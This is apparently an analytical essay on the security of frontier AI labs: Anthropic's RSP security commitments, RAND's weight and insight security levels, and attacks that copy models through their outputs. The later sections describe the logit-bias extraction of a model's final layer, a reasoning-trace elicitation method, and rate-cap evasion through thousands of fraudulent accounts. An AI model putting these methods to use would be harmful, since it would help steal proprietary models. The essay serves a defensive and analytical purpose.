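AI Lab Watch presumes that Anthropic changed the footnote because it had to meet the standard and could not meet the old version. The timing makes this plausible, but there are other explanations. The policy allowed temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network, and Anthropic may have found these too disruptive to continue. It may also have decided that the old footnote required too much.

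A later dispute showed how much depends on how "insider" is defined. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Habryka pointed out that Anthropic's models run in ordinary data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The standard covers corporate spies, and he argued that a team of spies with an executive's backing would have almost unlimited physical access to those machines.

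Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extends its ASL-3 protections to cloud environments but said he could not discuss specific partnerships. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, replied that the May revision had put this threat out of scope. He understood "insider" to include people at partner companies who have access, and cited a US government definition in support.

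Habryka estimated that this reading excludes 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas the people he asked had assumed 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. However, the footnote refers to access to "systems that process model weights", which more people probably have.

The number of people excluded affects the risk of theft. If each excluded person had a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying to steal the weights in a given year (an invented figure), the chance that at least one would try that year would be below 1 per cent with 75 people and 22 per cent with 2,500.

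Neither Habryka nor Karnofsky considered this particular theft likely. Habryka put the chance that any of the three cloud companies would attempt it within a year at about 6 per cent, and did not think Anthropic's choice was very reckless. Karnofsky said he would push for a clearer policy.

The May revision comes closest, of all the cases in this section, to inflation in the strict sense. Anthropic reduced what ASL-3 required, kept the name, and then declared that it had met the standard. Its protection probably did improve as it prepared for ASL-3, but outsiders could infer less improvement from the name than they could have in March. They would need to see Anthropic's internal assessments to know whether it would have failed the March version.

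### Turning a commitment into a recommendation

The May 2025 policy still promised more security for stronger models. If a model could dramatically speed up AI progress, it would need at least the ASL-4 Security Standard, which Anthropic said "would protect against model-weight theft by state-level adversaries". Anthropic had not yet written that standard, but it described the safeguards in its policy as "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning".

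In 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, but it released Claude Opus 4 without having done so, as Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Obsolete later clarified that a document linked from Anthropic's version history did discuss the change.

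Version 3 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" is now one of the recommendations. Anthropic gave several reasons:

- **It may be unable to do this alone.** Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that robust protection against states is "currently not possible" and will require help from the national security community.
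- **Stopping alone could make things worse.** If Anthropic paused while others continued, less responsible developers could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models.
- **The old rules had bad incentives.** GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research organisation, describes this argument. Declaring that a model had passed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it.

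The appeal to RAND is less convincing than it looks. RAND published its report in May 2024, almost a year before Anthropic repeated its promise, and the May 2025 policy listed the report as guidance. RAND's conclusion was also about SL5, but a promise to stop only standard operations by states would require SL4.

The disagreement about whether the promise was ever practical depends partly on what Anthropic meant by "state-level adversaries", which it never specified. Lisa Thiergart's talk *Security* also separates SL5 from SL4 and below, because she thinks SL5 requires coordination across industry and government. If Anthropic meant SL4, she would presumably say that a company could reach it by itself. If it meant SL5, the promise was unrealistic from the start for a single company.

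Habryka wrote that he had long considered Anthropic's security commitments unrealistically aggressive, and that people around the company had replied that security was important enough to justify them. In another online discussion, one participant argued that Anthropic's promise had misled people without a security background, who might have planned differently had they known that protection against states would take drastic measures. A second participant agreed that the goal was impractical, but had never heard anyone cite Anthropic's policy as a reason to pursue SL5. In this person's experience, people pursued it mostly because of RAND's report and arguments that governments might take over some AI development.

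Jeffrey Ladish, who used to work on Anthropic's security team, was more optimistic in his February 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. He said that protecting weights from the strongest states requires no new fundamental science, but guessed that it would take about a third of an AI company's total budget, which would put any company that did it alone at a disadvantage. On this view, the promise was technically possible but commercially very hard to keep.

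Version 3 is not an example of level inflation. Anthropic reduced its own commitments and announced that it had done so. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* reported that the company had dropped its core pledge, which was to stop training new models unless it could guarantee certain safeguards in advance. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, regretted that it could not keep its commitments but preferred an open retreat to "silently changing the RSP right before a release". (RSP stands for Responsible Scaling Policy.)

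The old rules probably encouraged inflated claims. If a company must reach a costly level before it can release a model and is running late, it can wait, decide that the model does not need the level, or make the level easier to reach. Now that Anthropic only recommends the level, it has less reason to misstate its security, but also less reason to improve it.

### Claims that nobody outside can check

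AI Lab Watch writes that a company "can't just choose to demonstrate its security-level even if it wants to". Publishing a full account of its defences would help attackers find the gaps, and readers would have to take a summary on trust. A lack of detected thefts wouldn't prove its security either, since the most capable thieves would probably go unnoticed.

In the exchange about cloud providers, Habryka agreed that Anthropic would be keeping its commitment if none of the providers could extract the weights. He accepted that Clinton could not give details, but remained sceptical because he had only Clinton's word.

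Anthropic backed its claim to have reached ASL-3 with a report that includes sections on the attackers it considered, "selected security measures" and audits. But its policy only required it to develop plans for audits and for sharing the findings with management. The planned audits included tests by expert hackers and independent checks of a sample of controls. The results would be good evidence if outsiders could see them.

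OpenAI's High standard calls for publishing summaries of the findings of internal and independent audits. AI Lab Watch says this sounds good but is vague, and claims that OpenAI has ignored similar commitments before. Many other companies promise less. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, seven of twelve developers scored zero for internal audit. The study assessed written commitments, so some companies may do more than they promise.

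The secrecy also makes it hard for companies to respond to each other. OpenAI allows itself to lower its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It could probably check whether a rival's chatbot refuses dangerous requests, but it has no obvious way to check how well the rival guards its weights. AI Lab Watch concludes that companies will reasonably worry that their competitors are cutting corners. Companies may then be neither rewarded for excellent security nor penalized for poor security.

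AI Lab Watch's claim is too strong if it means that no evidence is possible. A company could give an outside team access to its systems and let the team publish its opinion, which is the idea behind certification. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy includes external review of the company's risk reports. Readers would still have to trust the reviewers, but the reviewers could contradict the company.

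### Where the labs stand

Several people have tried to place the leading companies on RAND's scale. Ladish did so in a February 2024 talk, and Thiergart, who co-leads a task force that wants to make SL5 available to US developers, did so on 30 May 2025. On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported on the security of OpenAI and Anthropic, quoting Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security practices. Daily Sabah and Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* both summarise the report.

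Anthropic described its own security in a risk report that came out on 14 August 2026 and covered the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

| Date | Source | Reading | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Ladish | Most labs between SL2 and SL3 | An "informed guess" |
| May 2025 | Thiergart, in *Security* | Most labs finishing SL2 and moving solidly to SL3, some perhaps starting on SL4, some much lower | Her own estimate, "not publicly stated anywhere" |
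| August 2026 | Anthropic, as Gupta reports | Not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or states using advanced methods | The company's own assessment |
| December 2026 | Financial Times, as Daily Sabah reports | OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 | Security assessments and two unnamed people |
| December 2026 | Rosen, as Gupta reports | OpenAI and Anthropic "not even fully" at SL3 | Her study of both companies' practices |

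These readings are similar enough that "just below SL3" and "not even fully at SL3" could describe the same company. But Reuters could not verify the Financial Times report, and it is unclear from the summaries who carried out the assessments or whether they tested the companies against RAND's goal or its list. Rosen's reading is useful because she put her name to it, but she did not publish her evidence in these articles.

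Gupta writes that the assessments placed the companies "at or below Level 3", which would also fit a company at SL1. She concludes that their protections can deter cybercriminals, but that doesn't follow for a company even just below SL3.

Anthropic's admission about insiders fits Rosen's view. If "sophisticated insiders" still means employees with access to systems that process the weights, as it did in the May 2025 policy, Anthropic doesn't fully meet the goal of SL3. It could still truthfully say it meets ASL-3. Ladish warned in a talk that people were less familiar with RAND's levels than with Anthropic's. The similar names also make the two easy to confuse.

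The admission is also more credible than a boast would be, because the company had little to gain from it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi credits the company with revealing alarming information that it did not have to disclose. However, Anthropic also said it did not believe any leading developer had reached the required level. Anthropic can assess its own security, but it has much less evidence about its rivals if AI Lab Watch is right about how opaque companies are.

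Thiergart's "some SL4" seems to conflict with the later readings, which put two of the leading companies no higher than SL3. She most likely meant individual measures. A company can limit how fast data leaves its servers, an SL4 measure, before it has finished the SL3 list. Someone who counts measures might then place the company between SL3 and SL4, while someone who asks whether a dishonest employee could steal the weights might place it below SL3.

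From February 2024 to December 2026, the readings rose by less than one level. Companies may still have improved their security. Ladish said that Anthropic's security team grew from two part-time members to a few dozen people between 2022 and early 2024. Attackers have improved as well, which probably cancelled out some of the gains. The readings are also hard to compare, because Ladish and Thiergart described most labs, the Financial Times described two of the richest, and five people using different methods can easily differ by half a level.

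Rosen gave another reason for slow progress. According to Free Press Journal (2026), she said that stronger protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and restricting employees' access, all of which could slow AI development.

The readings don't show that either company inflated its level on RAND's scale. Anthropic claimed to meet ASL-3, whose May 2025 version explicitly excluded the insiders that SL3 includes, and OpenAI's High standard has no stated equivalent on that scale. Outsiders could compare a claim with a reading only if the company said which RAND level it had reached, whether it meant the level's goal or its list of measures, and whether it counted employees with access to the weights as potential attackers.

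## Protecting research know-how as well as weights

The security levels that companies claim, and outsiders' assessments of those levels, mostly concern model weights. A company could reach SL4 and still lose the methods it plans to use for its next model. Even perfect protection of the weights would not stop an engineer from explaining a new training technique to a friend at a rival lab.

RAND deliberately left research know-how out of its 2024 security levels, because an engineer can memorise a model's architecture and many employees need to know it. This is a good reason to start with weights, but an attacker who finds them well guarded may instead go after whatever the company found too hard to protect.

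### What counts as an insight

RAND published its answer, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, on 20 July 2026. It defines insights as the "novel techniques, methods, or design know-how" that materially improve AI systems, for example by making them cheaper to train. There are three kinds:

- methods for training a model, such as new architectures, better ways of cleaning data, and scaling laws, which predict how performance improves with more data and computing power
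- methods for improving a model after its main training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's preferences between answers to make a model more helpful
- methods for running a finished model, such as ways to make it faster or to get it to reason step by step

The definition covers both an idea and the code that implements it, so it includes a model's architecture, which the 2024 report left out. It excludes weights, raw datasets and knowledge that is already public. The 2024 report did not cover raw training data either. In analysing its expert workshop, RAND also counted knowledge of what does not work, which could save a rival months of failed experiments.

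### Why a recipe is harder to guard than a file

How hard an insight is to protect depends on its size, how many people need it, where it is stored, and whether outsiders can infer it from the product. A prompting trick fits into a few sentences, while a complete training pipeline may take tens of thousands of lines of code, too many to memorise. Many insights also exist in several forms at once. A training recipe, for example, may be in the code, in an internal document and in the heads of the people who wrote it, so a thief can pick whichever is easiest to reach.

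From SL2 upwards, a company keeps model weights on servers and off laptops, which rules out many attacks on employees' devices. Researchers can't work that way with research insights, because they have to read, discuss and change them.

Limits on outgoing data are almost useless for protecting research know-how. A limit of 400 kilobytes an hour is tight enough to protect a large model's weights for years, but a 1-kilobyte recipe would get out in nine seconds. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the fictional scenario AI 2027, estimates that stealing secrets takes about a million times less bandwidth than stealing weights. His own figures, 1 kilobyte against 2 terabytes a month, put the difference at about two billion times.

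RAND also found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. Its example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models. Workshop participants said an idea this compact could leak through an overheard phone call or a party conversation.

### Forty-four ways to get them

RAND lists 44 attack vectors for insights, in the same nine categories as before. It counts 38 as inherited from the work on weights and six as new:

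- former employees
- elicitation, which means drawing secrets out of someone in a seemingly innocent conversation
- surveillance from outside a building
- recording devices planted inside it
- shoulder surfing, or reading someone's screen in person
- poisoning a model's training data so that the model later leaks secrets

Five of the six consist of watching, listening or talking, and these old-fashioned methods still work. In a 2016 experiment at 46 companies, cited by RAND, testers captured sensitive information just by looking in 91 per cent of attempts, and needed less than 15 minutes in about half of them. Some of the inherited vectors also matter more for insights than for weights. Nobody could read terabytes of weights from a device's stray emissions, but a few lines of code picked up that way might be enough to give away a method.

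According to the report's summary, attacks that work through people are highly feasible even for amateurs. The chapter on attack vectors makes a narrower claim. Its examples of vectors open to everyone are exposed passwords, wrongly configured systems, former employees, social engineering and compromised software suppliers. They do not include bribery or planted job candidates, and in 2024 experts gave amateurs at most a 20 per cent chance of succeeding with either. The chapter refers readers to an appendix for the full scores, but that appendix covers a different subject and does not contain them.

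So the evidence supports only the claim that some human routes are open to every attacker. Even this is a problem for the lowest level, which is meant to stop amateurs. If an amateur can learn a secret by chatting to a former employee, that level needs a defence against it, but the main one it adds is a confidentiality agreement. Security training and formal exit procedures begin only at the second level.

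### The five insight security levels

The insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, use the same five classes of attacker as the levels for weights. These are the main measures that each level adds in RAND's benchmark systems:

| Level | Main measures | How research teams are separated |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Internal test models kept off the public internet, intrusion detection, confidentiality agreements that cover insights | No separation |
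| ISL2 | Encrypted devices, security training, exit procedures for departing staff | Managers share sensitive research only with teams that need it |
| ISL3 | No personal devices or USB drives, screening of new staff, software that flags unusual behaviour | Formal compartments with codewords, access lists and logged transfers |
| ISL4 | Networks cut off from the internet, shielded rooms, searches at the exit, limits on travel and remote work | Separate encryption keys for each compartment |
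| ISL5 | No remote work, government clearance or an equivalent, possibly living quarters on site | No one works in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, which have separate facilities and suppliers |

RAND thinks that ISL1 and ISL2 impose little burden and that many AI developers may already meet them. It compares ISL3 to what defence contractors and other security-conscious organisations already do. ISL4 and ISL5 would change how a company works, and some of their measures may be impossible without government help.

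### Compartments

Compartmentalisation means dividing secrets into groups and letting people see only the groups they need for their work. RAND calls it the central organising principle of the framework, and the experts strongly agreed that it was necessary.

RAND illustrates this with an imaginary researcher, Dr Chen, who chooses training data and needs to know how another team's efficient training recipe depends on the mix of data.

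- Without any security, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and she downloads it to her laptop.
- At ISL2, her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary.
- At ISL3, a researcher with access to the recipe writes a summary that leaves out the techniques, and software logs the transfer.
- At ISL4, two people have to approve the transfer, and her copy carries a hidden marker that identifies her if it leaks.
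- At ISL5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe. Her request goes through an administrative office, two researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff hand it over on a storage device.

Dividing staff and secrets into compartments limits how much one person can leak. In a rough calculation, Dean assumes that 0.5 per cent of the people with access to a leading US company's secrets are leaking them to China, as spies or under pressure. He says this roughly matches the share of spies among the 1,000 most important employees of the Manhattan Project. With 200 people, there would be a 63 per cent chance of at least one leaker, and if everybody can see everything, the same chance of losing all the secrets. If the company instead divides the people and secrets into ten equal compartments, each compartment has only about a 10 per cent chance of containing a leaker. On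 average, the company then loses about 10 per cent of its secrets instead of 63 per cent.

The chance that something leaks is still 63 per cent. Compartments work well when a thief needs many pieces to copy a model, but much less well when one short idea accounts for most of the value. A spy agency would also try to recruit people in the most valuable compartment rather than recruit at random.

AI tools can also weaken the separation between compartments. RAND warns that a coding assistant with access to a company's whole codebase may suggest code from one compartment to a programmer in another, even if the programmer isn't malicious.

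### One number for two assets

The 2026 report renames the levels for weights to WSL1 through WSL5, so "SL4" alone no longer identifies the asset. RAND expects a company's levels for weights and insights to differ in practice. It gives the example of a company that pursues WSL4 for its weights but stays at ISL2 for its insights because it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights.

A company's insight level cannot be higher than its weight level, because each insight level includes the measures of the matching weight level. A company at ISL4, for example, also meets WSL4. The levels are defined this way partly because stolen weights can reveal some of the methods behind them.

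If the company in this example announced that it had reached SL4, people would probably conclude that foreign spies could not easily steal its technology, even though by RAND's reckoning a criminal group or a disgruntled researcher might be able to take its methods. Some of the measures for weights, such as the insider threat programme, would also help protect the methods, so the real gap may be smaller than two levels, but a single rating would still hide it.

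Even a separate insight level doesn't fully describe a company's security, since each level applies to a particular insight. A company could keep its newest training recipe at ISL4 and everything else at ISL2. If it reported "ISL4", readers would need to know which secrets that level covered.

Dean rated the two assets separately more than a year before RAND did. He forecast both levels for "OpenBrain", a pseudonym for the leading US company:

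| Date | Weights | Secrets |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2 | 1 |
| December 2025 | 2 | 2 |
| December 2026 | 3 | 2 |
| April 2027 | 3 | 3 |
| August 2027 | 4 | 3 |
| December 2027 | 5 | 5 |

His definitions are more precise than RAND's because they state a probability, where RAND uses the phrase "can likely thwart". A company reaches a given level for weights if it has a 95 per cent chance of stopping the matching class of attacker from stealing them in under two months. For secrets, it must have a 95 per cent chance of losing no more than 1 kilobyte of the most useful 10 kilobytes from the past month. But nobody could test the definition for secrets, because a company would first have to agree on which 10 kilobytes were the most useful.

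Dean rates the security of secrets lower because about 1,000 employees had fairly broad access to them in 2024 and could probably reproduce them from memory. He thought someone might be able to steal something important by bribing an office cleaner with $5,000. He expects the number of people with access to reach 2,000 by the end of 2026 and then fall to 100 within a year, partly because AI will do more of the research. That would reduce the risk from people, but the AI systems would then hold the secrets and could also leak them.

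The forecast is a judgement written to support a scenario, and parts of it rest on very small polls. About ten participants in one session estimated a 50% chance that a US government project with 200 top researchers would include at least one spy or coerced person, despite efforts to prevent it. The forecast's table gives December 2027 for the top level of security for secrets, but its text gives 2028. Its figure for weights in December 2026 has held up fairly well, since the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. The assessments of companies' security in the previous section don't provide a similar check on the figures for secrets.

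### What a thief gains

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model immediately, without doing any research. A stolen research insight is useful only once someone trains or improves a model with it, which can take a great deal of computing power, data and skilled staff. A terrorist group would therefore usually prefer the weights.

A rival that already trains large models may prefer stealing a research insight to stealing weights, because it can apply the insight to every later model. RAND gives the example of RLHF. Someone who had stolen the technique before its publication would not have had a working model, but could have made every model they trained afterwards much more useful.

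RAND reports that better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a nearly threefold reduction each year. At that rate, stealing the latest methods would cut the cost of a $200 million training run to about $70 million for a thief whose own methods were a year behind, or to about $120 million for one six months behind.

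This probably overstates what one theft is worth. The figure describes progress across the whole field, and much of that progress was public, so no single company could have kept it secret. The figure also covers progress only through 2023, and a thief rarely gets everything at once.

The Chinese company DeepSeek shows how much good algorithms can do for a developer that already has a lot of hardware. RAND notes that DeepSeek's models competed with leading American ones on several tests despite using roughly a tenth of the computing power and budget. But the widely quoted cost of $5.6 million covers only the final training run, and analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. DeepSeek's success also came at least partly from its own innovations, so it doesn't show what a developer could achieve by stealing algorithms.

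Some insights, such as techniques for improving a model after it has been trained, take far fewer resources to use. RAND warns that small teams or even individuals could use these techniques to make publicly available models more capable. When the concern is dangerous abilities, these may be the insights most worth guarding.

The combination of WSL4 and ISL2 therefore looks odd. The attackers who justify WSL4 are states, which are also among the few with enough computing power and talent to exploit a stolen training method. A company that protects its weights against states should worry about its methods too. The best reason for stopping at ISL2 is probably the cost of going further.

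### Whether secrets last long enough

A sceptic would say that research secrets get out anyway, so protecting them isn't worth disrupting a company. Researchers take their knowledge with them when they change jobs, and RAND admits that former employees may not realise that what they know is proprietary. Other companies also discover the same things independently. Some insights give an advantage for only a few weeks, and others for years. Customers can spot some insights in the product itself, such as the idea of models that reason before they answer, and no security level can hide these once the product is on sale.

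*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) argues that export controls and similar tools can delay the spread of AI capabilities but may not contain them permanently. The argument is not about research secrets, but the same reasoning applies to them. If rivals would discover a method within six months anyway, even perfect security would delay them by at most six months.

Whether that is worth it depends on how much security slows research. Suppose secrecy preserves a six-month lead that theft would have erased, but makes the company's research 20 per cent slower. If a rival keeps up its own pace, the company loses 2.4 months of its lead every year and has none left after two and a half years. If security slows research by only 2 per cent, the lead lasts 25 years.

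Nobody seems to know which figure is closer for ISL4 or ISL5. RAND says these levels will probably cause more friction than the matching levels for weights, but it doesn't estimate how much. The measures suggest the friction would be high. At ISL4, the company reviews publications that touch on sensitive topics, and staff with access to the most sensitive insights must report relationships that someone could use to put pressure on them. At ISL5, the company makes no exceptions to its security rules, even when its systems are down. It also limits access to people with clearance from a single country, which would shut out many foreign researchers. RAND considers the ban on working in several compartments particularly difficult, because AI researchers often need to combine ideas from different areas.

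The sceptic's argument is therefore strong against putting everything under ISL4, especially insights that rivals will soon find, but much weaker against ISL2. A rule that people share sensitive work only with colleagues who need it adds little burden, and can be worthwhile even if the secret lasts only a few months. A company could accept the burden of a stricter compartment for the few methods that might stay secret for years, if it can identify them in advance.

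## Copying a model through its own answers

Each answer a model gives reveals a little about it, so a rival who collects enough answers may be able to build a similar model without access to the weights. Critics of graded levels therefore object that there is little point in protecting the weights while a company sells the model's answers to anyone who pays.

RAND's 2024 list of 38 attack vectors includes both model extraction and distillation, and its benchmark systems contain measures against them, so people who say RAND overlooked this problem are wrong. But RAND wrote those measures before anyone had described copying on the scale that AI companies reported in 2026.

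### Two kinds of copying

Model extraction is meant to recover a model's actual parameters, while distillation only produces a second model with similar abilities, whose parameters may be very different from the original's. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes two corresponding goals from earlier research. Fidelity requires a copy that behaves like the original on every input, while accuracy only requires one that performs as well on some kind of task.

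AI companies also routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The practice is disputed when a company distils a competitor's model against the competitor's terms of use.

Distilling a simple model can be cheap. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) targeted commercial embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that a search engine can find similar texts. The researchers collected pairs of texts and number lists from OpenAI and Cohere and used them to train two small, freely available language models. These "thief models" mimicked the originals accurately and at low cost. But an embedding model does only one job, so this result is weak evidence of how well someone could copy a chatbot that writes software and answers legal questions.

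### What researchers have extracted

Carlini and his colleagues carried out the first attack that recovered exact parameters from a commercial language model. It exploits the last step of the calculation, in which the model turns an internal list of *h* numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

scores = *W* · *g*(*p*)

Here *g*(*p*) is the internal list for a prompt *p*, and *W* is the model's last layer, a table with one row for each token and *h* columns. The vocabulary is much larger than *h*, which is usually a few thousand. GPT-4, for example, has about 100,000 tokens.

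Every list of scores is therefore a combination of the same *h* columns. An attacker can find *h* by collecting the scores for more and more random prompts until each new list is a combination of the earlier ones, which happens after *h* lists. When the researchers tried this on Pythia 1.4B, an open model whose *h* is 2,048, the number of lists that were not combinations of earlier ones stopped rising at almost exactly 2,048. The same calculation also yields *W*, except that an unknown *h* by *h* table mixes its columns together.

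Commercial services did not show all the scores, so the researchers had to reconstruct them. OpenAI's interface gave the probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers raise the scores of chosen tokens by a fixed amount. The researchers pushed four tokens at a time into the top five, using the fifth as a reference, and then subtracted the amount they had added. At four tokens per query, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries for each prompt. They reduced the number of queries by making the model repeat a token, so that one query returned several lists of probabilities.

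With OpenAI's permission, the researchers recovered the whole last layer of two older models, ada and babbage, for less than $20 in total. They also found the exact value of *h* for two versions of GPT-3.5, for $200 and $800 in queries. OpenAI confirmed these values and asked the researchers not to publish them. The researchers estimated that extracting the last layers of the two GPT-3.5 models would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but did not do so.

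Carlini and colleagues warned the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. A company can make the attack about ten times as expensive by stopping customers from combining the two features. Removing the adjustable push altogether would stop every version of the attack in the paper, but honest customers would lose a useful feature.

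The last layer is a small part of a model. In LLaMA 65B, the largest open model the researchers tested, it has 8,192 columns and 32,000 rows, or about 262 million of 65 billion parameters (0.4 per cent). They saw no obvious way to get past this layer, because the earlier ones are not simple multiplications that an attacker can undo. They did not expect to steal a whole commercial model bit for bit.

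The experts RAND consulted had views on extraction ranging from very easy to obviously infeasible. RAND points out that today's models, unlike cryptographic systems, were not designed to resist it, and that attackers have extracted secrets even from systems that were. Its example is a mobile phone algorithm whose secret key an attacker could recover by using the algorithm repeatedly, though that key was tiny compared with a model. So far the evidence favours those who doubt that whole models can be extracted, and the copying that companies and governments complained about in 2026 was distillation.

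### What RAND prescribes

RAND spreads its countermeasures over three levels:

| Level | Measure | Effect on extraction | Effect on distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Cap on how fast each login can get answers | Slows down a single account | Slows down a single account |
| SL3 | Monitoring of queries, by user and across all users | May reveal strange queries | May reveal many accounts working together |
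| SL4 | Small random changes to the model's outputs | Blurs the exact numbers an attacker needs | Probably little, because the text stays useful |
| SL5 | Same response time for every query | Presumably hides clues about the model's structure | None |

The effects in the last two columns are inferences from how the attacks work. RAND warns that measures specific to AI are less reliable than most of the others on its lists.

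The random changes at SL4 are similar to a defence that Carlini and colleagues tested, which adds noise to the scores. Enough noise would prevent their attack, but it could also make the model less useful. This conflict is worse with distillation because the student model learns from the same text that customers read, and answers that are useful to customers are usually also useful as training data.

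RAND's experts gave the lowest score to extraction for every attacker class up to OC3, but not to distillation, so under RAND's rule a company already needs a defence against distillation at SL3. If SL3 requires stopping well-funded rivals from mimicking a model as well as stealing the file, a company with a popular chatbot may fall short of SL3 however well it guards its servers. People who place companies on the scale presumably have break-ins in mind and don't count mimicry.

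### The campaigns of 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of copying abilities from its Claude models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies to politically sensitive questions that would pass censorship |
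| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, data analysis, use of tools and computers |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. It says the companies got around this by using commercial services that resell access. One of these services, it says, ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers.

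DeepSeek gave Claude finished answers and asked it to imagine and write out the reasoning behind them, so hiding a model's reasoning from customers does not fully protect the model. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, which let it use Claude as the judge when training its own model by reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for good answers).

Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from IP addresses, signs in their infrastructure and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In some cases, industry partners had seen the same activity on their platforms. Anthropic did not publish this evidence in a form others could check. It also has an interest in the result, since it supports American limits on chip exports to China and used the campaigns to argue for them. Still, other companies have made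 similar complaints. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in January 2025, according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*, and The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI* reports that Google has also flagged attacks on its models.

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, then wrote in a memo that foreign actors were using tens of thousands of accounts to copy American models. He promised to share intelligence with companies and to explore action against those responsible. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies on Anthropic's list, and claimed that the Chinese government probably knew about the copying. They called distillation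 the "critical core" of these companies' development.

The advisory's lists of models need some caution. It dates DeepSeek's copying for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the sources it lists include GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. R1 had been out since early 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, but the dates as printed can't all be right. Their list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published. These problems do not refute the main claim, which agrees with Anthropic's account.

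China's commerce ministry denied the allegations and claimed that the US had "extensively distilled Chinese models", ITPro reports. The foreign ministry called them false. China also threatened "countermeasures" if the US used the issue to hold back Chinese developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The same article mentions a South China Morning Post claim that the American company Thinking Machines used models including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model. If that is true, the practice is not limited to Chinese companies, although using a model with published weights is different from evading a ban.

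### Why a cap on each account is not enough

Sixteen million exchanges through 24,000 accounts is about 670 per account. RAND's SL3 measure limits how many tokens per second one login can receive. RAND gives 100 tokens per second as an example and argues that even this rate would probably make stealing all the weights take months.

Suppose that an average answer has 1,000 tokens, which roughly fits the agencies' description of billions of tokens from millions of requests. The whole campaign then comes to 16 billion tokens. At 100 tokens per second, the time it takes depends on the number of accounts:

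| Accounts | Exchanges per account | Time to collect all the answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 million | 5 years |
| 100 | 160,000 | 19 days |
| 24,000 | 670 | Under 2 hours |

The cap would seriously hinder a company with a single account, but a company using 24,000 accounts would never reach it. To make the campaign take a year, Anthropic would have had to limit each account to fewer than two exchanges a day, which would have driven away its paying customers.

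Some accounts made far more exchanges than the average. Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, an average of between 3,400 and 34,000 each. Even at the top of this range, an account limited to 100 tokens per second could finish in four days. But an account with 34,000 exchanges stands out much more than one with 670, so a limit on each account's total use, rather than its speed, might have forced Moonshot to use more accounts.

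The same arithmetic applies to the purpose RAND gave for the cap. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits. At 100 tokens per second, one account would need about 150 years to receive as much information as a 1-terabyte model holds, far longer than the months RAND cited. With 24,000 accounts, it would take a little over two days. These are the shortest possible times, for a thief who has broken in and hides pieces of the weights in the answers. Nobody has shown that extraction from outside comes anywhere near that speed. Still, a limit on each account only protects a company that can stop one customer from opening thousands of accounts.

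Limits on total outgoing data don't help against distillation either. Sixteen billion tokens of text take up roughly 64 gigabytes, less than the 100 gigabytes that the company in Rinberg's example sends its customers every day. Producing the answers would cost under $80,000 at RAND's 2024 estimate of less than half a cent of computing per thousand tokens. Customers pay more than the computing costs, but even ten times that amount would fit into the $1 million budget of an OC3 operation.

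### Spotting the copying and spoiling it

RAND's monitoring measure is more promising than its cap. At SL3, RAND asks companies to look for anomalies across all users at once, to catch attacks that "many fictitious users" carry out together. Anthropic says it did roughly this. A request for expert data analysis can look harmless on its own but suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations of it. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training.

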